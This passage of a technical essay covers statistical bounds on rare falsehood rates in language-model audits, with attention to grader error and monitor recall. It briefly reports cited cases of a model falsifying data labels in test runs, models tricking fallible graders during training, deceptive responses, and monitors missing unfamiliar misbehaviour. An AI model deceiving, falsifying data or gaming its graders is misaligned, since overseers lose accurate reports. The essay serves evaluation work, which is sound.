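Real information can make a prior much more useful. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. A prior matching these beliefs carries about as much information as data from 28 earlier patients. With this prior, the 95% upper limit on the risk after 167 patients without a reaction is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. A developer could build a similar prior from audits of earlier models if the new model resembles them.

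Giving each prompt its own prior can distort the estimated falsehood rate when the audit has few answers per prompt. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate probability for each prompt from repeated answers to it. The paper applies this method to refusals of harmful requests and to preferences between models, rather than to falsehoods. Each prompt gets an independent prior from the beta family, which includes the uniform and Jeffreys priors. The method suits audits with many answers per prompt, but the developer has only one. With a uniform prior on each prompt, one true answer gives an average posterior falsehood probability of 1/3. Averaged over 3,000 prompts, the estimated falsehood rate is therefore 33% after a clean audit, with very little apparent uncertainty. The estimate is this high because the 3,000 independent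 priors together imply near certainty, before the audit, that the overall rate is about 50%. A single prior on the overall rate avoids this problem.

### What engineers learned from ultra-reliable software

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before anyone audited language models. Some civil aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long it would take to test for such rates. A system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. A test with no failures has to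 run about three times as long to rule out that failure rate at 95% confidence, because the rule of three applies to hours as well as answers.

The number of inputs matters, not the time. In Butler and Finelli's example, a flight-control program handles ten inputs a second, so its failure rate per input would have to be below 3 in 10^15. If a program receives only one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Language models are closer to this second case, since a developer can generate answers in parallel. But Butler and Finelli warn that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it, and this is even more likely with factual answers.

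Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian inference. With a prior meant to represent ignorance, a program that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours. They also show how confident engineers would need to be before a feasible test to reach a required level of confidence after it. In their example, an engineer who gives a program a 50% chance of running for a million hours after it passes a 1,000-hour test must already have given it a 46% chance before the test.

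Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so when a developer corrects faults as they turn up, later ones take longer to find and correcting them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose engineers corrected faults this way during testing. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was about 70 times. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and the only test of that is another long run without failure. If the developer retrains a model after finding a falsehood, the earlier clean answers came from a different model and don't automatically count towards the new one's bound.

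Combining several systems doesn't remove the need for long tests either. Three independently written programs could vote on each output, so that one faulty program would do no harm. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a century and would probably finish without seeing a joint failure. Similarly, if a developer let three language models vote, a clean audit would give little evidence that their mistakes are independent.

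Some critics thought this showed that probabilities were the wrong tool, and others took it as a reason to certify software without measuring its failure rate. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a review written about twenty years after the original work, supports neither group. Littlewood and Strigini still prefer to state uncertainty as a probability, and they deny having set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what testing can show. The limit depends on how much testing is feasible and how much confidence the user wants. By then, faster computers had made much longer tests possible, which made the reliability of the checking procedure a bigger concern. They also argue that good engineering practice is evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than evidence for any particular low failure rate. Such evidence supports putting some of the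 prior on a failure rate of exactly zero.

But few people can state a complete prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) therefore looks for conservative claims that can rest on an expert's uncertain judgment. The basic idea is to specify only part of the prior and assume the worst about the rest. Suppose other evidence makes the developer 90% sure that the falsehood rate is at most 1 in 10 million, but the developer has no idea how high the rate might be otherwise. The chance that the next million answers contain no falsehoods is then at least 81.4% before any audit and at least 81.6% after the clean audit of 3,000.

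The audit adds so little because, in the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability falls on rates near 1 in 170,000. A model with such a rate would probably state no falsehoods in 3,000 answers but about six in a million. If the audit instead found no falsehoods in 3 million answers, the guaranteed chance would rise to about 89%.

### How far a clean audit should change a belief

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a test result can change someone's mind, whatever they believed before. The calculations are about tests for harmful outputs and use assumed rather than measured harm rates, but the same mathematics applies to falsehoods.

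The method compares two possible rates, an elevated rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s. A clean result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by the likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the strongest evidence for the acceptable rate, so the ceiling in that direction is set by a clean result at the largest n the budget allows.

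Kaur's main example is a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then 0.77, so someone who gave the two rates equal odds would lower the probability of the elevated one from 50% to 44%. The developer's 3,000 clean answers give a ratio of 0.22, which lowers the probability from 50% to 18%. But if the two rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the same 3,000 answers give a ratio of 0.985, and the probability stays close to 50%.

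Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed for a chosen ratio. In Kaur's table, the acceptable rate is always half the elevated rate.

| What a clean result must achieve | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
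| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row is the ordinary 95% bound. It needs fewer trials than a tenfold change in the odds because it requires only that a clean result be unlikely at the elevated rate. A tenfold change also requires a clean result to be much more likely at the acceptable rate, which is difficult to achieve when the two rates differ only by a factor of two.

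The right row depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur divides the harm from releasing an unsafe model by the harm from an unnecessary delay and calls the result L. The tester should release the model only when the odds that it has the elevated rate are below 1/L. If a bad release does 100 times as much harm as a delay and the odds start out even, the last row applies. The developer's 3,000 answers would meet that standard for an elevated rate of 1 in 100, but not for 1 in 1,000.

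Kaur argues that critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless go too far, because clean results are strong evidence against common faults. A clean run on 520 prompts cuts the odds of a 1% harm rate more than tenfold. But the same run is nearly uninformative about rare faults. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, no clean result can even halve the odds of a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such faults, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

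The report on these tests also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. One failure is 1/r times as likely at the elevated rate on the trial where it occurs, where r is p_s/p_u, while the other trials still count as clean. Writing x for n · p_u · (1 − r), the clean result changes the logarithm of the odds by about −x and the single failure changes it by about ln(1/r) − x. The two have equal size when x is half of ln(1/r), which gives

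p_u = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this rate is 1.33 in 1,000. For the developer's 3,000 answers, it is about 1 in 4,300. Below this rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and the gap widens quickly as the rate falls. At 1 in 100,000, one failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds of the elevated rate, while a clean result lowers them by about 0.3%.

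When the elevated rate is above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Once the elevated rate is more than twice the crossing rate, a single failure also favours the acceptable rate. For example, a tester would expect about five failures in 520 trials at a rate of 1%, and two or three at half that rate, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. The two results favour different rates, with the clean one stronger, only when the elevated rate is between 1.33 and 2.67 failures per 1,000.

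The comparison also depends on the acceptable rate. If the developer wants to know whether the reference model's rate is exactly zero, one false answer shows that it isn't, no matter how many other answers are true. The only remaining doubt is whether the grader was right to call that answer false.

Kaur also assumes 100,000 trials, which matters most when checking takes a lot of work. Testers can get more evidence from each trial by using a procedure that often finds the fault in bad models and seldom finds it in good ones. A well-designed deliberate search might do this.

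## What if the answers are related or the grader makes mistakes?

A clean audit of 3,000 answers gives a 95% upper bound of 0.10% only if the answers are independent and the grader labels every one correctly. Related answers provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and a careless grader can find no falsehoods even when the model states many. Both problems raise the bound, but the developer can't work out by how much from the clean audit alone.

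### Several answers to the same prompt

Suppose the developer had only 300 prompts and sampled ten answers to each. This also gives 3,000 answers, but if the model is wrong about the fact behind a prompt, several of the ten answers will probably be false. Statisticians measure this similarity within groups with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if the answers to each prompt are either all true or all false.

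With a prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the measured falsehood rate is

Var(q)/a + E[q(1 − q)]/(a · m).

Here q is the probability of a false answer to one prompt, and E and Var are its average and variance over prompts. Extra answers to the same prompts reduce only the second term, while new prompts reduce both. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and ρ is 0.1, one answer to each of 3,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.058 percentage points, and ten answers to each of 300 prompts give 0.080. Unlimited answers to the 300 prompts would lower the standard error only to 0.058.

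Sampling several answers per prompt makes sense when new prompts take a lot of work to prepare. If preparing a prompt takes c times as much work as grading one more answer, the most efficient number of answers per prompt is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.1 and c = 4, that is six. For a developer who can draw prompts from a large log with almost no work, one answer per prompt is most efficient.

The variance also equals the variance for independent answers, p(1 − p)/n, multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten answers per prompt and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 3,000 answers give about as much precision as 1,580 independent ones. The same correction applies to prompts written from a common template. Kaur gives a design effect of 3.4 for families of 25 prompts with ρ = 0.1. An audit of 3,000 prompts written from 120 such templates would give about as much precision as 880 independent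 prompts, with a bound of 0.34%.

The design effect is only approximate here because it corrects the variance, while the bound after a clean audit depends on the chance of finding no falsehoods. Two language models with the same falsehood rate and the same ρ can differ in that chance. Kaur therefore recommends a beta-binomial model, which assumes that q follows a beta distribution across prompts and gives the chance of a clean audit directly. The table compares several assumptions for 300 prompts with ten clean answers each.

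| Assumption | Equivalent number of independent answers | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All answers independent | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| Falsehoods only on prompts that the model gets wrong one time in ten | 1,950 | 0.15% |
| Design effect, ρ = 0.1 | 1,580 | 0.19% |
| Each prompt always answered truly or always falsely | 300 | 0.99% |

In this example, the design effect is too pessimistic and ignoring the clustering is too optimistic. The developer can't tell from a clean audit which row is right, because 3,000 identical labels can't be used to estimate ρ. They can borrow a value from earlier audits that did find falsehoods, or use the last row, which is safe for any ρ. The last row is also right at temperature 0, because the ten answers to a prompt are then normally identical.

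OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes an extreme case of repetition. Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, ran the model 10,000 times on one simulated research task, and it falsified data labels in 17 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and the model falsified no labels. Those 20,000 runs give an upper bound of 0.015% for that task with that explanation, but they provide very little evidence about other tasks. The difference between the two sets of runs shows how much a rate can depend on the prompt.

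Repeated sampling is more useful for studying individual prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeatedly sampled answers to about 90 safety prompts at temperatures of up to 0.8. Models that looked similar after three answers per prompt at temperature 0 could have quite different failure rates. A failure was any response that a judge model didn't label both safe and coherent, so the rates include gibberish and don't measure falsehoods.

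Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial and warns that shared conditions on the servers could make the resulting uncertainty estimates too small. The assumption is reasonable for one prompt, since the software samples each answer separately. For an average over prompts, differences between the 90 prompts add uncertainty that sampling more answers per prompt doesn't reduce.

Developers don't always make clear which unit they count. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each and reported four cases where a response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four prompts out of 328 give a 95% interval of 0.33 to 3.09% for the share of prompts that cause trouble. But users receive responses, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses it scored were harmful. Even if each reported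 case was a prompt with at least one harmful response, the number of harmful responses could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24 to 1.2% of the total.

Kaur also warns against counting questions as separate trials when an interviewer adapts each one to the previous answer. A hundred such questions make up one trial, and an independent repeat would have to start again with a different interviewer or random seed.

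### Falsehoods the grader misses

If a grader catches a share s of the falsehoods and never flags a true answer, it flags answers at a rate of s · p, where p is the true rate of falsehoods. A clean audit then gives an upper bound on s · p, which the developer divides by s to get a bound on p. If the bound is 0.10% with a perfect grader, it rises to 0.125% when s = 0.8 and 0.20% when s = 0.5.

The developer has to measure s, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the grader catches 80 of 100 answers that the developer already knows to be false. At 97.5% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson method from the previous section gives a lower limit of 70.8% for s, and the upper limit on the flag rate is 0.123%. Dividing 0.123% by 70.8% gives an upper limit of 0.17% on the rate of false answers. Each of the two limits has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with at least 95% confidence.

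This calculation also assumes that the 100 known falsehoods are as hard to spot as the ones in the audit, but they are probably easier. A tester who plants falsehoods tends to write ones that a careful reader would recognize. If the developer has already used the grader to filter training data or set rewards, training will have removed many of the falsehoods that the grader catches and left those it misses. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5 system card of August 2025 that models may learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning, because this earns a high reward.

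OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much s can depend on difficulty. OpenAI uses a language model to monitor its coding agents for misaligned behaviour, including deception and actions such as getting around restrictions. The monitor rates the severity of each case from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, it gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of its attempts, but on 63 transcripts that they considered borderline, it did so in only 69%. If a grader caught only 69% of falsehoods, the developer's bound would be 0.145%.

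The 97.6% figure is less certain than it looks. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, so the 210 ratings come from only 21 independent cases. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the lower 95% limit on s would be 87%.

A value of s measured this way does not account for kinds of falsehood that the grader never recognizes. The total rate is the sum of the rates for every kind, and a clean audit puts an upper bound only on the rates of the kinds that the grader can catch. If a grader checks dates and names against an encyclopedia but accepts every invented quotation, a model could invent a quotation in 5% of its answers and still have a clean audit.

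OpenAI tried to estimate how its monitor would handle unfamiliar problems. It removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again on examples of that category. Of the examples that had been rated 3, 95% still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3. Since OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, most of these examples would not have reached a person. The test is sensible, but it can only use kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already recognized.

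In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) study language models that grade factual answers without a reference answer. Such a judge may not know the relevant fact or may be confidently wrong, and neither problem is visible in its verdict. Their system measures the judge's uncertainty and accepts the verdict only when it is below a threshold. Otherwise the judge searches the web and tries again, and if it is still uncertain, the system leaves the answer for human review.

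Badshah and colleagues chose the thresholds using separate answers with known labels. For any given pair of thresholds, they put a Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. When they allowed a 20% error rate, one judge, without searching the web, accepted about 45% of the answers to questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia test.

A grader with a 20% error rate may be acceptable for comparing models that are often wrong, but in the developer's clean audit every verdict is "true", so every wrong verdict is a missed falsehood. Showing that at most 0.1% of verdicts are wrong would take about 3,000 accepted verdicts, all correct, on answers with known labels. The developer would then have checked as many answers as in the original audit.

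### True answers the grader flags

When falsehoods are rare, most of the grader's flags can be false alarms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers is false, and the grader catches 80% of false answers but also flags 0.5% of true ones. In 10,000 answers, it will flag on average about 50 true answers and 0.8 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct.

With this grader, the developer would expect about 15 false alarms in 3,000 answers and have less than a 1 in a million chance of a clean audit. A clean audit therefore shows that the grader rarely flags true answers. It may be accurate, or it may seldom flag anything, so the developer still needs to measure s.

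If an audit does produce flags, the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, estimates how many of them are genuine. Write f for the false-alarm rate and π for the share of answers flagged. Then

π = s · p + f · (1 − p), which gives p = (π − f)/(s − f).

In the example, the expected flag rate is 0.508%, from which the formula correctly gives a falsehood rate of 0.01%. But the number of flags varies from audit to audit by about 7 in either direction, which moves the estimate by about 0.09 percentage points, nine times the true rate. Reducing this error to half the true rate would take more than 3 million answers, even if the developer knew s and f exactly.

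Uncertainty in f adds to the uncertainty in the estimated falsehood rate. If the developer measured f on 2,000 true answers and the grader flagged 10 of them, the 95% interval for f runs from 0.24% to 0.92%. Putting these limits into the formula gives falsehood rates of about 0.34% and −0.52%. Software often replaces a negative estimate with zero, which a careless reader could mistake for a clean result.

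### Deception rates from real traffic

OpenAI has published several rates based on conversations like those its users have. For GPT-5, it used a monitor on each model's private reasoning to flag responses that misrepresented that reasoning or the model's actions. This is closer to counting dishonest answers than falsehoods. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal test set, the monitor's precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 81%, and its recall (the same as s) was 84%.

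Multiplying the monitor's 2.1% flag rate by its 81% precision and dividing by its 84% recall gives an estimated true rate of 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. But precision depends on how common deception is in the test set. If half of the test conversations were deceptive, the published figures would imply that the monitor flags about 20% of honest responses. It can't have done so in real traffic, where it flagged only 2.1% of all responses, so its precision there could be quite different from 81%. With a recall of 84%, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero, if nearly all the flags were false alarms, to 2.5%, if none were.

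The comparison between the two models is more reliable. If the monitor has the same s and f for both, subtracting one flag rate from the other cancels f, and the true rates differ by about 3.2 percentage points. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.5 shows how this assumption can fail. OpenAI's monitor flagged more fabricated facts in the new model's responses than in those of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models.

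The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 has newer figures for coding tasks inside OpenAI. The company gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 54,218 tasks with simulated tools. A monitor rated 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at severity 3 or higher. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Low-severity flags, which include overstated confidence and unjustified claims of success, were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

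At rates this low, even a few false alarms matter. A monitor that wrongly gave a severity of 3 to 0.05% of harmless attempts would produce about 27 flags in 54,218 tasks, most of Astra's total. Neither model received a severity of 4, the level for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three puts the rate of such flags below 0.0055%. But OpenAI says only false alarms and synthetic tests of the monitor have ever triggered this level, so nobody has measured how often it would catch a genuine case.

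Developers can also compare a forecast with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They used GPT-5 Thinking to grade responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about tool use, and applied the same grading instructions to the simulated and the real responses. They say their rates are the outputs of graders that may be imperfect. If the grader misses a kind of deception, both the forecast and the later rate will omit it, so a match between them is not evidence that the grader is accurate.

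Williams and colleagues also had to handle zero counts, because they compared rates by dividing one by another. To keep the ratios finite, they estimated the rate of K cases among N responses as (K + ½)/(N + 1). For the developer's clean audit, this gives an estimated falsehood rate of 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000. After a clean audit, however, the estimate depends only on the number of answers, so the developer shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

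### Adding human checks

The simplest way to remove false alarms is to have a person review every flagged answer. In the example with 10,000 answers, the reviewer would check about 51. At five minutes each, this would take a little over four hours, compared with more than 800 hours for checking every answer. The developer can also make the grader more sensitive and have the reviewer remove the extra false alarms.

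An audit still counts as clean if the reviewer finds that every flagged answer is true, but the reviewer may also miss falsehoods. If the grader catches 80% of falsehoods and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, together they catch 72%, so a clean audit of 3,000 answers gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the falsehood rate. Human labels are not always better than a model's. When OpenAI checked the factuality grader it used for GPT-5, people agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

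Reviewing flagged answers doesn't catch the falsehoods that the grader misses. To look for those, the reviewer can check a random sample of unflagged answers. If all 600 answers in a sample are true, the rate of missed falsehoods is below 0.5% at 95% confidence, but that bound is too loose to help the developer. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human checks, almost as many as an audit without a grader.

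Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label in one estimate. A grader labels a large number of answers, N, and a person labels a random sample of n. Writing g for the grader's label and h for the person's, with 1 meaning false, the estimate is

average of g over all N answers + average of (h − g) over the n answers with both labels.

The second average corrects the grader's mistakes, so the estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, as long as the human labels are correct and the sample is random. The estimate's precision depends on how often the grader and the person disagree. If N is very large, its variance is about Var(h − g)/n, compared with Var(h)/n from the human labels alone.

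With 5% of answers false, s = 0.8 and f = 0.5%, prediction-powered inference needs about a third as many human labels as an audit that ignores the grader, for the same precision. With the same grader and a falsehood rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 50 times as many, because false alarms are about 50 times as common as falsehoods and make up nearly all the disagreements between the grader and the human labels. Later versions avoid this increase by giving the grader's labels less weight, but at this falsehood rate they would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 1%. The original method helps only if f is below about s · p, which in this case is 8 false alarms per 100,000 true answers.

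If the grader flags nothing and the person agrees on every answer in the sample, the estimate and its estimated variance are both zero. The usual formula then gives a confidence interval of zero width, even though the true rate is still uncertain. The developer would have to return to exact bounds, including one on the falsehoods that the grader misses.

### Several candidates, early stopping and reused answers

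A developer who audits several models and keeps one with a clean audit can correct for the extra chances of a lucky result. With k candidates, the developer divides the permitted error δ by k and calculates each bound as 1 − (δ/k)^(1/n). The chance that any of the bounds is wrong is then at most δ. With 3,000 answers per model, the 95% bound is 0.10% for a single model, 0.20% for 20 candidates and 0.33% for 1,000. The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k, but the developer has to count every candidate, including those that failed.

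The same correction applies to choosing a grader. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) write instructions that turn a general language model into a filter for malicious requests. They aim to limit the share of attacks the filter misses while letting through as many harmless requests as possible. An auditor who tries many sets of grading instructions faces the same problem, with missed falsehoods in place of missed attacks.

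In their simpler method, Jawad and colleagues create N sets of instructions using one part of the data. They use separate data to calculate a bound for each set, dividing the permitted error by N. Among the sets whose bound is low enough, the method selects the one that passes the most harmless requests, and it selects none if no set qualifies. Badshah and colleagues face a similar problem because they search over many pairs of thresholds, and the guarantee for a fixed pair doesn't cover a pair chosen by searching. They correct for the search only in a more conservative version of their method.

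Dividing by N works when the candidates are fixed before certification, but if the developer uses the audit results to write the next candidate, the candidates depend on the audit data. Jawad and colleagues handle this with a procedure called Guess-and-Check. It calculates a bound from the training data and, if that bound is low enough, compares it with the bound from the protected data. If the training bound is more cautious, the procedure releases it and reveals only that the check succeeded. Otherwise, it releases a rounded result and counts a failure. After too many failures, it stops the search. In tests on four datasets of attacks, the chosen instructions kept missed attacks within the target on new data. The method assumes that the protected examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones.

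Early stopping is a problem even with a single model. Suppose the true falsehood rate is 0.1%, and the developer stops as soon as the ordinary 95% bound falls to that level. This takes about 3,000 answers with no falsehoods, 4,700 with one, 6,300 with two, 7,800 with three or 9,200 with four. If the developer could stop at only one of these points, the chance of passing would be 5%. If the developer can stop at any of the five, the chance is about 12%, and it keeps growing if the audit continues.

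Sequential methods let the developer check the results after every answer. One of them keeps a running score that starts at 1. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer multiplies the score by 0.9995/0.999 after each true answer and by 0.5 after each falsehood. Each factor is the probability of that result at a rate of 0.05% divided by its probability at a rate of 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1% or higher, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Without falsehoods, this takes about 6,000 answers, twice as many as an audit of fixed size, and each falsehood adds about 1,400.

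Even with these corrections, a developer can't train on the audit answers and then use them again as evidence. Suppose an audit of 3,000 answers finds five falsehoods, and the developer retrains the model on corrected versions. If the model learns only those five corrections, it will pass the same audit, but its falsehood rate on other prompts will stay near 0.17%. An audit of 3,000 new prompts would have less than a 1% chance of finding no falsehoods. Using the answers to choose training settings or improve the grader can cause a weaker form of the same problem. The developer needs fresh prompts to audit the retrained model, and has to keep them out of training until the audit is over.

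## Can importance sampling measure a rate too low to observe?

Importance sampling can measure a falsehood rate far too low for an ordinary audit to detect, if the developer knows or can find out where the falsehoods are concentrated. The developer samples mostly from there, then gives each falsehood less weight in the estimate to reflect how rarely it would occur in normal use. The estimate covers only falsehoods that the sampling can reach, so it isn't an upper bound on all falsehoods, and a developer can't tell from the results whether a whole kind is missing.

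### Reweighting a sample

As before, the falsehood rate is p = Σ D(x) · q(x), where q(x) is the chance of a false answer to the prompt x. Now suppose the developer draws prompts from a different distribution G, called the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by G(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ G(x) · [D(x)/G(x)] · q(x), summed over all prompts x.

The right side is an average over prompts drawn from G, so the developer samples n prompts from G, counts each false answer as w(x) = D(x)/G(x) and each true answer as zero, and divides the total by n. If G produces a prompt 1,000 times as often as D does, a false answer to it counts as a thousandth of a falsehood. According to *Monte Carlo*, Owen's (2018) lectures on simulation, this works only if G has a positive probability wherever a falsehood is possible. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it is right on average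 over many repetitions.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks about the terms of an obscure legal settlement, the model answers these prompts falsely 30% of the time, and it never states a falsehood otherwise. Its overall rate is 3 in 100,000, and an audit of 3,000 answers would find no falsehoods 91% of the time. If a developer instead collects 1,000 such prompts, about 300 of the answers will be false. Each prompt has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimated overall rate is 0.3 × 1/10,000, or 3 in 100,000. The standard error of the 30% is √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the standard error of the overall rate is about 5% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 14 million answers for the same precision.

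The developer also has to know what share of prompts are about settlements, which here is 1 in 10,000. A log of 4 million prompts would contain about 400 of them, so estimating the share from the log would add another error of 5%. Sorting prompts by topic takes much less work than checking answers against the facts, and software can do most of it.

Sampling this way also reduces the share of flags that are false alarms. The previous section described a grader that catches 80% of false answers and flags 0.5% of true ones. In 100,000 ordinary answers from this model, it would flag about 500 true answers and two or three false ones. In the 1,000 answers about settlements, it would flag about 240 false answers and three or four true ones.

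### How precise the estimate is

The variance of a single draw is the average of its square minus the square of its average. A false answer to x adds w(x)² to the average square with probability G(x) · q(x), and G(x) · w(x)² equals D(x) · w(x). The average square is therefore Σ D(x) · q(x) · w(x), or p · W, where W is the average weight of the falsehoods that occur in normal use. Subtracting p², dividing by n and comparing the square root with p gives

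relative error = √((W/p − 1)/n).

With ordinary sampling, every weight is 1, so W is 1. By Owen's rule, an error of 10% then takes about 100/p samples, or 100 billion answers for a rate of 1 in a billion. In the settlement example, W is 1/10,000, so W/p falls from about 33,000 to 3.3.

The error would be zero if W equalled p. For that to happen, the developer would have to draw only false answers, in the same proportions as in normal use. Every weight would then equal p, and a single draw would give the right rate. Nobody can build this ideal proposal without already knowing the rate and where all the falsehoods are, so practical methods try to approximate it.

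A proposal that makes the event common can still give a poor estimate. Owen considers a software project with ten tasks of random length, which takes 18 days on average, and estimates the probability that it takes more than 70. His first proposal made every task four times as long on average. Of 10,000 simulated projects, one then carried 43% of the total weight, and the sample was worth about five equally weighted draws. Many of the lengthened tasks had no effect on the finishing date, but each still changed the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that had to follow one another worked much better. With 200,000 simulated projects, he estimated the probability at 3.2 in 100,000, to within about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with ordinary sampling.

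*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, the necessary sample size is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the distribution of interest and the proposal. For a rare event, the distribution of interest is the ideal proposal. Ordinary sampling from a model with a falsehood rate of p has a divergence of ln(1/p), so it needs on the order of 1/p answers. For the prompts about settlements, the divergence is only 1.2 nats. The result shows how the sample size grows, but it's a poor guide to the number of samples needed. Owen calculates that one of the paper's theorems would guarantee 95% confidence only if the sample size were more than 6 trillion times the exponential of the divergence.

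### Falsehoods that the proposal misses

The settlement example assumed that the model never states any other falsehood. A developer would have to test this assumption, and might have only the 3,000 clean answers from the original audit to test it with. Those answers are consistent with a rate of up to 0.10% on the other prompts, over thirty times the rate measured on settlements. If the developer calculates a 97.5% bound for each group and adds them, the bound on the overall rate is about 0.126%. Nearly all of it comes from the original audit, so further work on settlements can't lower it by much.

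A proposal that draws only prompts about settlements breaks Owen's condition if other prompts can also produce falsehoods. The standard remedy is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the sample from the original distribution. Owen suggests a share of perhaps a tenth or a half. If the share is a half, no weight can exceed 2, and the estimate is unbiased no matter which prompts produce the falsehoods.

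An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. Suppose the model also answers 0.1% of the other prompts falsely, and the developer draws 1,000 prompts, half of them on average from the original distribution. There is a 61% chance that none of these ordinary prompts produces a falsehood. The estimate is then about 0.003%, with a calculated standard error of less than a tenth of that, although the true rate is 34 times as high. In the other 39% of cases, each falsehood on an ordinary prompt adds 0.2 percentage points, so the estimate is too high. Over many repetitions the estimates would average out to the true rate, but the developer makes only one. A true answer to an ordinary prompt that was wrongly flagged as false would also add 0.2 points, so a person would have to check every flag.

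Engineers who simulate failures of safety-critical systems have the same problem. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that a proposal that misses one of the regions where failures occur can underestimate the failure probability without detection. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) works through a case with two such regions and a proposal built around only one. If the missed region contributes much of the failure probability, the results look the same as they would for a smaller set of failures.

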